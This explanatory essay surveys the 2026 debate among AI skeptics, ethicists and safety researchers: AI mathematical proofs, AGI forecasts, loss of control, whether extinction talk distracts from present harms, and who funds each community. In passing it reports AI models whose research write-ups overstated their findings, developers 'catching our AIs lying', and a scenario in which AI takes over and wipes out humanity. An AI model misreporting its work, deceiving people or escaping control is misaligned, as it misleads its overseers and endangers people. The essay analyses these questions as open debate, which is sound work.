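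Gary Marcus, who signed the 2023 pause letter, thinks language models are unreliable by themselves and work best when engineers combine them with software that follows explicit logical rules. He denies that anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He also thinks the industry earns too little to justify what investors have put into it.

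The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is at the other end of this dispute. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. In their detailed scenario, AI takes over coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of the scenario's two endings, the AI wipes out humanity. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though many readers took the title as a firm date. Their median forecasts, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later.

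### How well do models perform on tests?

In mathematics, the skeptics' case became much weaker in 2026. Early in the year, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said in an interview for Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, was a good baseline for what AI could do. By September, Litt (2026) was writing in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI systems were "autonomously resolving major open questions".

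In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI released a proof for the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. In October the company released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of these problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Grossman (2026) noted in *Mathslopapocalypse*, a column critical of the release, that OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and revised 14 within a day. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

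djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had fallen. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

Some skeptics had replied to earlier results that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, where one lucky construction is enough. But djbinder found that, among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues got a similar share, 21%, for the October release. They also point out that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it failed on nine out of ten. That is a good reason not to expect an answer to any given question, though mathematicians hadn't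 solved those problems either.

*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, an August 2026 essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". As a claim about solving open problems, this was outdated after about two months. It is easier to defend if "capable" also covers choosing worthwhile questions and explaining the answers to other people.

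Models have done much worse at research on AI itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their findings. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

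Both studies are small and predate newer models, but they still support the skeptics' argument that success in one demanding field is weak evidence of success in another. Narayanan and Kapoor, with several coauthors, have proposed that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. The difference matters for products, since a company can accept a model that solves only one open problem in ten but can't rely on one that gets a tenth of its invoices wrong.

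### Do models understand what they write?

Bender's best-known argument that language models don't understand language predates ChatGPT. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), she and the computational linguist Alexander Koller defined meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what a speaker intends to convey with it. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders. It learns which messages tend to follow which and begins to answer in one islander's place, managing small talk well. Then the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus fails because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning.

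People can test only part of the argument. The octopus fails at a new, practical request, while current models handle many such requests well. Bender could reply that they do so because of enormous amounts of text and training on human feedback, which the octopus never had. But if "understanding" means having intentions and a connection to the world, no test score can establish it. Bender therefore asks for a theory of how a system reaches its answers, which a harder test wouldn't provide.

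Geoffrey Hinton, the most prominent scientist on the other side, told the CBS program *60 Minutes* in 2023 that AI systems can understand. People who agree with him usually argue that any system able to solve unfamiliar problems in a subject must have some working model of that subject. The 2026 proofs strengthen this argument because nobody could have found them by repeating the text of earlier proofs.

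The phrase "stochastic parrot" has lost the most credibility. Aaronson (2026) titled a blog post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. He had to add a note because so many readers missed the irony and scolded him for using a demeaning term about systems that had just proved the Riemann hypothesis. The joke is effective against anyone who took the phrase as a limit on what models could do, but less so against Bender's claim about meaning, which proving theorems would not refute.

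Safety researchers can mostly stay out of this argument, because a system that competently pursues a harmful goal is dangerous whether or not it understands anything in Bender's sense. Ethicists can also stay out of it when they criticize how an agency uses software. The question matters most for people who think the machines will soon stop improving because they lack understanding, or who trust an answer because it is fluently written.

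### How fast will models improve?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

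Their main evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

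METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If growth is 1.9 times the old rate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. This fits the 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI that Lifland and colleagues derive from the report. In August, their own forecasting model had implied less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group.

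They reasonably concluded that the model was wrong, but a surprise that large is also a reason to doubt the measurement. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says one possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

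Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the company's reason as keeping confidential information from speeding up its rivals. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Lifland and colleagues support the forecast with several simpler calculations. One extends the recent trend in AI's "research taste", roughly its judgment about which experiments to run, and gives a date in the second half of 2027. Another extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated and gives late 2027. A third extends staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work and gives mid-2028. The dates are close together, but these methods rely heavily on Anthropic's data or on METR's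 reading of it. If Anthropic's assessment of itself is too optimistic, several of the forecasts will be wrong in the same direction. Lifland and colleagues write that they published hurriedly and may have made modeling errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

Epoch AI's experiment suggests that AI is not about to take over AI research. If it were, one would expect it to do better than 15% at reproducing the gain from a single human idea. However, a company can get a large speed-up from AI that writes code, runs experiments and finds bugs while people supply the ideas. The step from that kind of AI to a superhuman researcher is the least certain part of the forecast.

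Nobody in this dispute has a good way to measure what AI can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, another METR report, that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. There is strong evidence of rapid improvement, but the prediction that it will end in fully automated research within about a year rests mostly on extrapolation.

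### How fast will AI change the economy?

On this question the skeptics have the best evidence. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had raised US economic output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Those gains come from building AI, and he called the signs that using it had raised productivity "debatable and not large".

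Narayanan and Kapoor's stages would explain this, since mathematicians and programmers can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital has to test it, train people and work out who is liable for mistakes. Marcus instead thinks companies hold back because the products aren't trustworthy enough, in which case better regulation or more patience wouldn't help much. Both explanations can be true, and Furman's figures don't distinguish between them.

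In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the mathematical results OpenAI released in October, but he expects uses to follow once people understand the ideas, as they usually have in mathematics. Computer security also shows a gap between discovery and effect. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that reports of software flaws had risen a lot, while databases of flaws that attackers exploit had grown much more slowly.

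The AI Futures Project would not count any of this as a refutation. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can do all white-collar work to arrive in the future, and its economic effects would be very different from those of AI that helps with some of that work. Small gains in 2026 are therefore compatible with their forecast, but gains that are still small at the end of 2027 would be much harder to reconcile with it.

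### Could people lose control?

Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If such a system designs its successors, a flaw in its goals could pass to more capable systems before anyone notices. They therefore want an industry-wide pause or slowdown, followed by an international agreement.

Bender and Hanna consider the scenario a fantasy because they think AI has no mind that could want anything. Safety researchers have a good answer to this objection, which is that a program can work toward a result without wanting it in any human sense. They have more trouble explaining how the program would get enough power to resist people.

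In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Someone has to give the system access to money, machines or infrastructure, so companies, governments and individual users have several chances to limit what it can do. They can also demand a record of good behavior before granting access.

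The AI Futures Project would reply that the critical deployment happens inside the AI company. A system that does the company's research needs neither customers nor a regulator's approval, and competition pushes managers to give it more freedom. This is probably the most important disagreement between the two groups. The constraints on deployment that Narayanan and Kapoor describe work best in hospitals, banks and courts, but the danger that worries Kokotajlo would begin inside AI companies, where those constraints are weakest.

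Direct evidence that people could lose control of AI is limited. In a New York Times interview that Prospect quoted in 2025, Kokotajlo said "we're catching our AIs lying". He described cases in which a model seemed to know that its statement was false. Such cases show that developers don't fully control what their models do, but not that a model could evade its developers for long, keep itself running or seize resources. People who fear loss of control make a conditional claim about systems that don't exist yet, and nobody can check it the way a computer checks a proof.

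### How have dated predictions fared?

Almost everyone underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that as recently as July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof of the hypothesis in the 2040s, and that just before the proof appeared, they expected it around 2035. Claude's estimate was no better, at a 0.05% chance of success within 40 days.

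The mathematician Terence Tao was right about AI's progress in mathematics. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, he predicted in 2023 that AI could become a reliable coauthor in mathematical research by 2026. Marcus can also claim a success, having predicted in 2024 that methods based on formal verification, in which software checks every step, would help mathematics more than other fields.

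The AI Futures Project has overestimated some parts of AI progress and underestimated others. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, when more data had come in. Yet by November, Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up in research due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. Models scored lower than the forecasters had expected, but AI seems to have contributed more to research at that level than they had assumed.

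| Prediction | Date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tao: AI could be a reliable coauthor in mathematics by 2026 | 2023 | Correct |
| Marcus: verification will help mathematics more than other fields | 2024 | Correct so far |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues: measurable milestones for 2025 | April 2025 | Too fast; progress ran at 65–75% of the predicted pace |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: adoption in high-stakes fields will lag by decades | April 2025 | Too early to judge; small productivity gains fit |
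| Essay on Schneier's website: AI is nowhere near experienced mathematicians | August 2026 | Wrong about solving open problems |
| AI Futures Project's model: under 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November | August 2026 | Probably too slow; METR's estimate implies 1.7 |
| Metaculus: Riemann hypothesis solved around 2035 | November 2026 | Wrong by about nine years |

Some statements can be mistaken for failed predictions. In August a Claude model made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. The article covered one paper and made no forecast, but anyone who relied on it to judge where AI was heading was surprised three months later.

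Few of the prominent people in this dispute have changed their minds. Tao moved from skepticism to cautious use of AI, and Litt's descriptions of what it can do changed completely within a year, but both are mathematicians who never belonged to any of the three communities. Marcus called the May result on Erdős's conjecture "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (2026), and he called the November result amazing, but he did not change his view of the industry. Narayanan and Kapoor have renamed their newsletter, formerly "AI Snake Oil", and now write more about AI's medium-term effects. They describe this as a change of subject in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, and they are expanding their thesis into a book.

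The forecasters revise their dates most often, partly because they publish numbers that events can prove wrong. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecasts slightly earlier again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The forecasters' fear of losing control of AI has not changed with these revisions.

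### How did each side read the Riemann proof?

Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the code passed several independent checks. A version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes Alpöge calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". So mathematicians know the hypothesis is true but have little idea why.

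Marcus, the skeptic, accepts the result but denies that it means much for AI in general. He argues that Alpöge guided the models for months and that current AI could not have found the proof alone. He also stresses the role of Lean and its library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, which people built over many years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable, so he expects the method to stay mostly within mathematics. He compares the result to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and led to little else.

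Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, supports part of this. He says that he chose the general approach and steered the work toward a promising special case, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also credits Claude with a central idea that he found astonishing. That idea can't be attributed to Lean, which mainly checks proofs that someone else has found. The point about human guidance also fits other results less well. By Leech and colleagues' account, the model used an average of about three hours of ordinary computing per problem in the October release, although OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the problems.

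Safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky saw the same proof as cause for alarm. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he calls the Riemann hypothesis the math problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI. He expects the methods to work for anything developers can definitely test, including making better AI. He compares the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which can't be used to build an ordinary bomb, though the factory may be able to enrich it further.

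Marcus and Yudkowsky disagree less about the proof than their tone suggests. Both think that AI now does best where software can check the answer. Marcus emphasizes how much of life can't be checked that way, while Yudkowsky thinks that AI research can be. Epoch AI's October experiment bears on Yudkowsky's view, because the models did badly at inventing a training method even though such methods are easy to test. If newer models scored much better on a method they hadn't seen, that would favor Yudkowsky.

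The leading AI ethicists have been less conspicuous in this debate. The closest thing to an ethical reading is *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede. They argue that people should be able to share a proof, follow it and gain insight from it. By that standard, 17 million lines of code that nobody understands aren't a proof. They also mention the worry that human mathematicians may have no work left. Their definition is stricter than most mathematicians' practice, and it doesn't make the hypothesis any less true. But they ask whether the people in a field are better off when a company's machine answers its great questions, a question that neither Marcus nor Yudkowsky treats as central.

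The Association for Human Mathematics had objected more bluntly to OpenAI's October release: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." The objection resembles ethicists' usual questions about who decided to build an AI system and who has to live with the consequences. Aaronson, whose concerns are closer to those of safety researchers, found the sentence silly because nobody had asked the mathematician Ramanujan for his identities either. But he agreed that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better, both toward mathematics and, much more importantly to him, in how they handle the pace of AI development and alignment.

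## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

AI ethicists claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, which gives them a reason to challenge predictions of superintelligence rather than ignore them as merely wrong. If people had talked less about extinction, the argument goes, present harms would have received more public concern, press coverage, research money or legislators' time. The evidence is different for each. Experiments suggest that warnings of extinction do little to reduce the public's worry about present harms. The agenda of the UK government's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park provides better support for the claim.

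### The case for the claim

In June 2023 a Nature editorial compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. It argued that fear of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It said the fear also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists lead the discussion. Amba Kak, the director of the AI Now Institute, told the journal that industry leaders were in effect deciding, through their letters, who counted as an expert. That could leave people who study biased software with less influence on governments, even if readers stayed just as worried about it.

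Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of AI Now, called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" in 2023. In a Slate interview that Belshaw excerpts in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she describes AI as statistical systems that companies train on surveillance data. By Belshaw's summary, she contrasts the harm that marginalized people suffer now with harm that might one day reach the very powerful. If she is right, the danger comes from a business model that regulators could restrict today but leave alone while they discuss rogue machines.

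Few people who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms explain how this would happen. Blake Richards and three co-authors try to in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that institutions, like people, have finite attention, and that interest concentrates on one subject because people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a way it could happen that doesn't depend on public opinion. If governments define AI safety as preventing future catastrophes, officials will automatically give research on present harms a low priority and leave the experts on those harms out of their deliberations, without anyone having to decide that discrimination matters less.

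AlgorithmWatch, a European organization that investigates automated decisions, has published a careful version of the claim and a much blunter one. In the careful version, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to longtermist arithmetic. They conclude that the two sides can't share priorities, because one side's method is designed to override the other's. This is a strong objection against strict longtermists, but a weaker one against safety researchers who, like Häggström, argue from the danger to people alive today.

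Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the blunter version of this argument in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. He contrasts AI executives with tobacco executives, who played down the danger of their product, and argues that the AI industry emphasizes future dangers to make current ones look small. He notes that European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had accepted in the United States. He says she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. This sequence fits his theory, but it could also be explained by the Commission's worry that European companies would fall behind. He concedes that a secret agreement among executives is unlikely.

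The claim is also common outside AI ethics. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that AI might wipe out humanity within years, and Evan Hubinger, a current Anthropic employee, publicly put the chance above 10% within a decade. Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that ten years of such talk had mainly made AI companies richer and more powerful. He lists the pause letter, which he signed himself, among the "doomers'" publicity successes. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who is enthusiastic about AI, complained that fear of extinction leaves no room to discuss how companies could use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*).

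### A fixed pool or a growing one?

Häggström describes two models of what happens when one of two neighboring fields gets more attention. In the first, total attention is fixed, so the other field gets less. In the second, the field getting more attention makes people care about the whole subject, and some of the new interest goes to the other field.

Suppose AI's effects on society get 100 units of attention, 20 for safety and 80 for ethics. If safety's share rises to 50% and the total stays at 100, ethics drops to 50. The total would have to grow to 160 for ethics to keep its 80. If it grew to 200, ethics would get 100, more than before, even though its share had fallen from 80% to 50%. An ethicist who looks at shares and says ethics lost ground that year can therefore be right, as can a safety researcher who looks at totals and says it gained attention.

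Comparing totals before and after isn't enough either, because ChatGPT brought a huge audience to the subject at about the same time. If the pool would have grown to 200 without any talk of extinction, and ethics had kept its 80% share, ethics would have had 160 units, so 100 is a loss even though it is more than before.

Whether extinction and present harms compete for attention probably depends on the resource. A newspaper can print more stories about AI, and a foundation can move money to AI from another cause, but a summit has a limited number of sessions.

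Häggström found that calls for the other side to stand aside come overwhelmingly from ethicists, though he places himself mainly in AI safety and may notice attacks on his own side more readily. The asymmetry would also make sense if the ethicists were right that they are losing attention, since they would then have more reason to complain. Häggström says one should find out whether this crowding-out is real before blaming the ethicists for the conflict, and in 2024 he considered the question unanswered. He is more confident in the abstract of the version published as a book chapter in 2026, where he attributes the perceived conflict mostly to misunderstandings.

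Even if extinction talk did take attention from present harms, that might not have been a mistake. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply to Nature's editorial, applies a principle from risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Whittaker considers the disaster a ghost story, so for her any attention it receives is wasted. Many safety researchers want both subjects discussed, as Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued in Time in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), but that helps only if the total attention available can grow.

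### Do warnings of extinction change what the public worries about?

The best evidence on public concern is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines, with short summaries, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style constant.

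The warnings raised people's belief that AI could cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is right, concern about immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The table shows how ratings of immediate harms changed, compared with the control group.

| Question about immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
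|---|---|---|
| Is AI likely to cause them, or capable of it? (1–5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| How likely are they within ten years? (1–10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| How large would their impact be? (1–10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases, though only the change of 0.18 is clearly larger than chance would produce. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance, so they also report corrected P-values. Only one result favors the distraction claim, a drop of 0.42 in perceived impact, and its corrected P-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

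The third and largest experiment did not repeat the drop. A rough calculation from its published figures puts the true effect between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4 on a ten-point scale. The simple average of the two experiments is a fall of about 0.15 points. The title is slightly too strong, because the results are consistent with a small distraction as well as with none. They make a large one unlikely, at least right after people read the headlines.

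Participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

The experiments test only the effect of reading a few headlines once, while the public has lived with the subject for years. Rating scales also allow total concern to grow, since anyone can give a high score to both kinds of risk, whereas a voter or a minister often has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but they based their conclusion on the ratings. The participants were paid survey-takers on the platform Prolific, balanced by ideology and gender but not a random sample of either country.

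A small earlier experiment, cited by Häggström, points in the same direction. In a 2023 study for a course on AI safety, Friedrich surveyed 82 people, many of them students, and varied whether the questions on AI safety or those on AI bias came first. People who answered the safety questions first were no less concerned about bias, and they supported policies against it somewhat more (a standardized effect of 0.23). The increase in policy support was the only significant effect among several that Friedrich tested, so it may be due to chance. People who were more concerned about one kind of risk also tended to be more concerned about the other. The correlation was 0.28, but with so few people the true value could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47.

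No independent team seems to have repeated the Zurich experiments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review from September, counts them as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves the wider question open. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. According to the review, the experiments can't settle questions about agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

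### Did ethicists lose attention or money in 2023?

Erich Grunewald tried to answer part of this question in December 2023 by comparing the months before and after that spring's open letters. He works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the safety camp. Häggström and several later writers rely on his comparison.

Grunewald found that Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" went up after extinction became a major news story. Prominent ethicists and skeptics gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before, and the follower counts of Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan each jumped suddenly around that time. He also estimated how searches for existential risk affected other searches, controlling for general interest in AI. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, an ethics organization, rose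 by 0.3 and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

Funding for work on present harms also continued. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its yearly support for DAIR rose by about two-thirds.

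Grunewald rightly called each piece of evidence weak. His statistical model assumes that no hidden cause drove both kinds of searches, which is hard to believe in the year after ChatGPT. Foundations plan grants months ahead, so a grant in August may reflect decisions from before the letters. The follower counts are weak evidence because reporters often asked Bender and Whittaker to respond to warnings of extinction, and people may have followed them for those responses without learning more about harms such as discrimination.

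The comparison rules out the bleakest version of the claim, in which ethicists lost their audience and funding within months. It can't show how much of either they would have had in a year without the letters. The comparison could be repeated with the warnings of September 2026. Hubinger's post alone had more than 37 million views when Marcus reproduced it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI companies were worried even before the warnings because the public disliked AI and despised data centers.

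### Are legislators distracted?

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six colleagues list four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy discussions, companies steering debate toward the future, and politicians writing laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

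They doubt most of the causal links, because ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment and technology executives were influential long before they talked about extinction. On legislation, they note that President Biden's October 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. They judge the claim largely unsupported but admit some real trade-offs. For example, cleaning bias and toxicity out of training data may help with present harms without reducing the risk of extinction. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

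These examples show that politicians can deal with both subjects, but not what they would have done with more time, and even a vetoed bill takes up months of a legislature's attention. Introducing a bill is easier, and according to Grunewald, members of the US Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference during 2023.

Loi and colleagues give a specific example of influence on the other side. In 2022 a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, placed Max Katz on Senator Martin Heinrich's staff. Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's forums on AI policy. The placement shows that people with ties to effective altruism had access to an important office. Showing that this access drew attention away from present harms would also require knowing which subjects the forums left out and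 whether Katz had anything to do with their omission.

### The Bletchley summit

The agenda of the Bletchley summit, held on November 1 and 2, 2023, is a better test because the time was fixed, the government chose the guests, and anyone could see which subjects got a session. Of four roundtables on risks, Grunewald counted three on matters related to existential risk and one on other subjects, including democracy, civil rights and fairness.

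On October 30, more than 100 organizations and individuals criticized the AI Summit in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023), whose group Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group, published the text in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*. The signatories included Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute and union federations with tens of millions of members. They called the summit a closed-door event, "overly focused on speculation" about systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. They wanted the summit to address people who lose their jobs or are refused loans because of an algorithm. In a separate statement, Amnesty International (2023) asked the government not to let speculation about "existential threats" lead the event.

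The organizers had said in advance that they did not mean to minimize bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought that existing international processes and national governments could handle those better. Swoboda and colleagues defend this division of labor by comparing it to climate summits, which focus on global warming and leave habitat loss and air pollution to others.

The defense is reasonable for problems such as unfair dismissal, which national law can address. It is less convincing for software that a few companies sell all over the world. It also depends on national governments doing their part, but Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group pointed out that British public bodies were already using AI in ways that exposed people to error and bias. The defense also doesn't address the objection from Kate Bell of the TUC that unions had no proper representation. The government could have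 invited more unions without changing the topics.

At Bletchley, discussion of existential risk took up time that ethicists wanted for present harms. It is harder to say whether they lost out overall, because fear of existential risk also helped bring the summit about. The government cited the possible existential danger of AI when it announced the event in June. Without that fear, there might have been no summit, and therefore no session on fairness.

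The summit also gave its critics an audience. Computer Weekly reported their protest, and the organizations held their own forum in London the day before the summit opened. On the opening day, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. The total attention available was fixed inside Bletchley Park but growing outside it. However, people still needed to be inside to have a say in what governments agreed to.

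A House of Lords committee soon opposed the government's priorities. It concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee's list of those problems included security risks such as cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation, but not discrimination or workers' rights, the main concerns of the open letter.

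By the Paris summit of February 2025, policymakers had shifted their attention away from existential risk, as the think tank Brookings reported with approval. If talk of extinction had been the main reason present harms were neglected, those harms should then have received more attention. But governments could just as easily have neglected them again, this time because they hoped for investment and growth.

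## Who funds each community, and what does the money show about motives?

Safety researchers depend heavily on a few rich donors and on the AI companies themselves. Ethicists rely on foundations, universities and sometimes technology companies, and skeptics mostly on academic salaries and readers. Critics accuse each group of saying what its funders or customers want to hear. The records show that money gave some people access to government and influenced what others studied, but they contain almost no evidence that anyone is lying about what they believe.

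### Where the money comes from

The best-known safety funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main backer is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians into the field, lists it as a grantmaker alongside the Cooperative AI Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the British government's AI Security Institute. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX also funded safety work until it collapsed in 2022. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) reports that the exchange's Future Fund gave $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker in the same circles. AI companies also employ safety researchers directly.

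These sums are hard to total because funders don't announce every grant, and they are also hard to sort by cause. In June 2026 Coefficient Giving offered $10–30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (2026). This money is not for preventing extinction, and even the lower figure is more than seven times the $1.33 million that the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League in 2023.

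Foundations like Ford support many of the independent ethics institutes. Philanthropies announced more than $200 million in funding during the Bletchley summit, which gives an idea of the scale but doesn't show how much was spent. Universities pay the ethicists who teach there, and technology companies fund some academic research and have employed ethicists, including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google.

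Skeptics have no comparable network of funders. Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan are professors who also write books. Gary Marcus publishes a newsletter, and Narayanan publishes another with Sayash Kapoor. Authors don't have to disclose what a book or newsletter earns, so there are no good figures for this group's income.

### What a grant can prove

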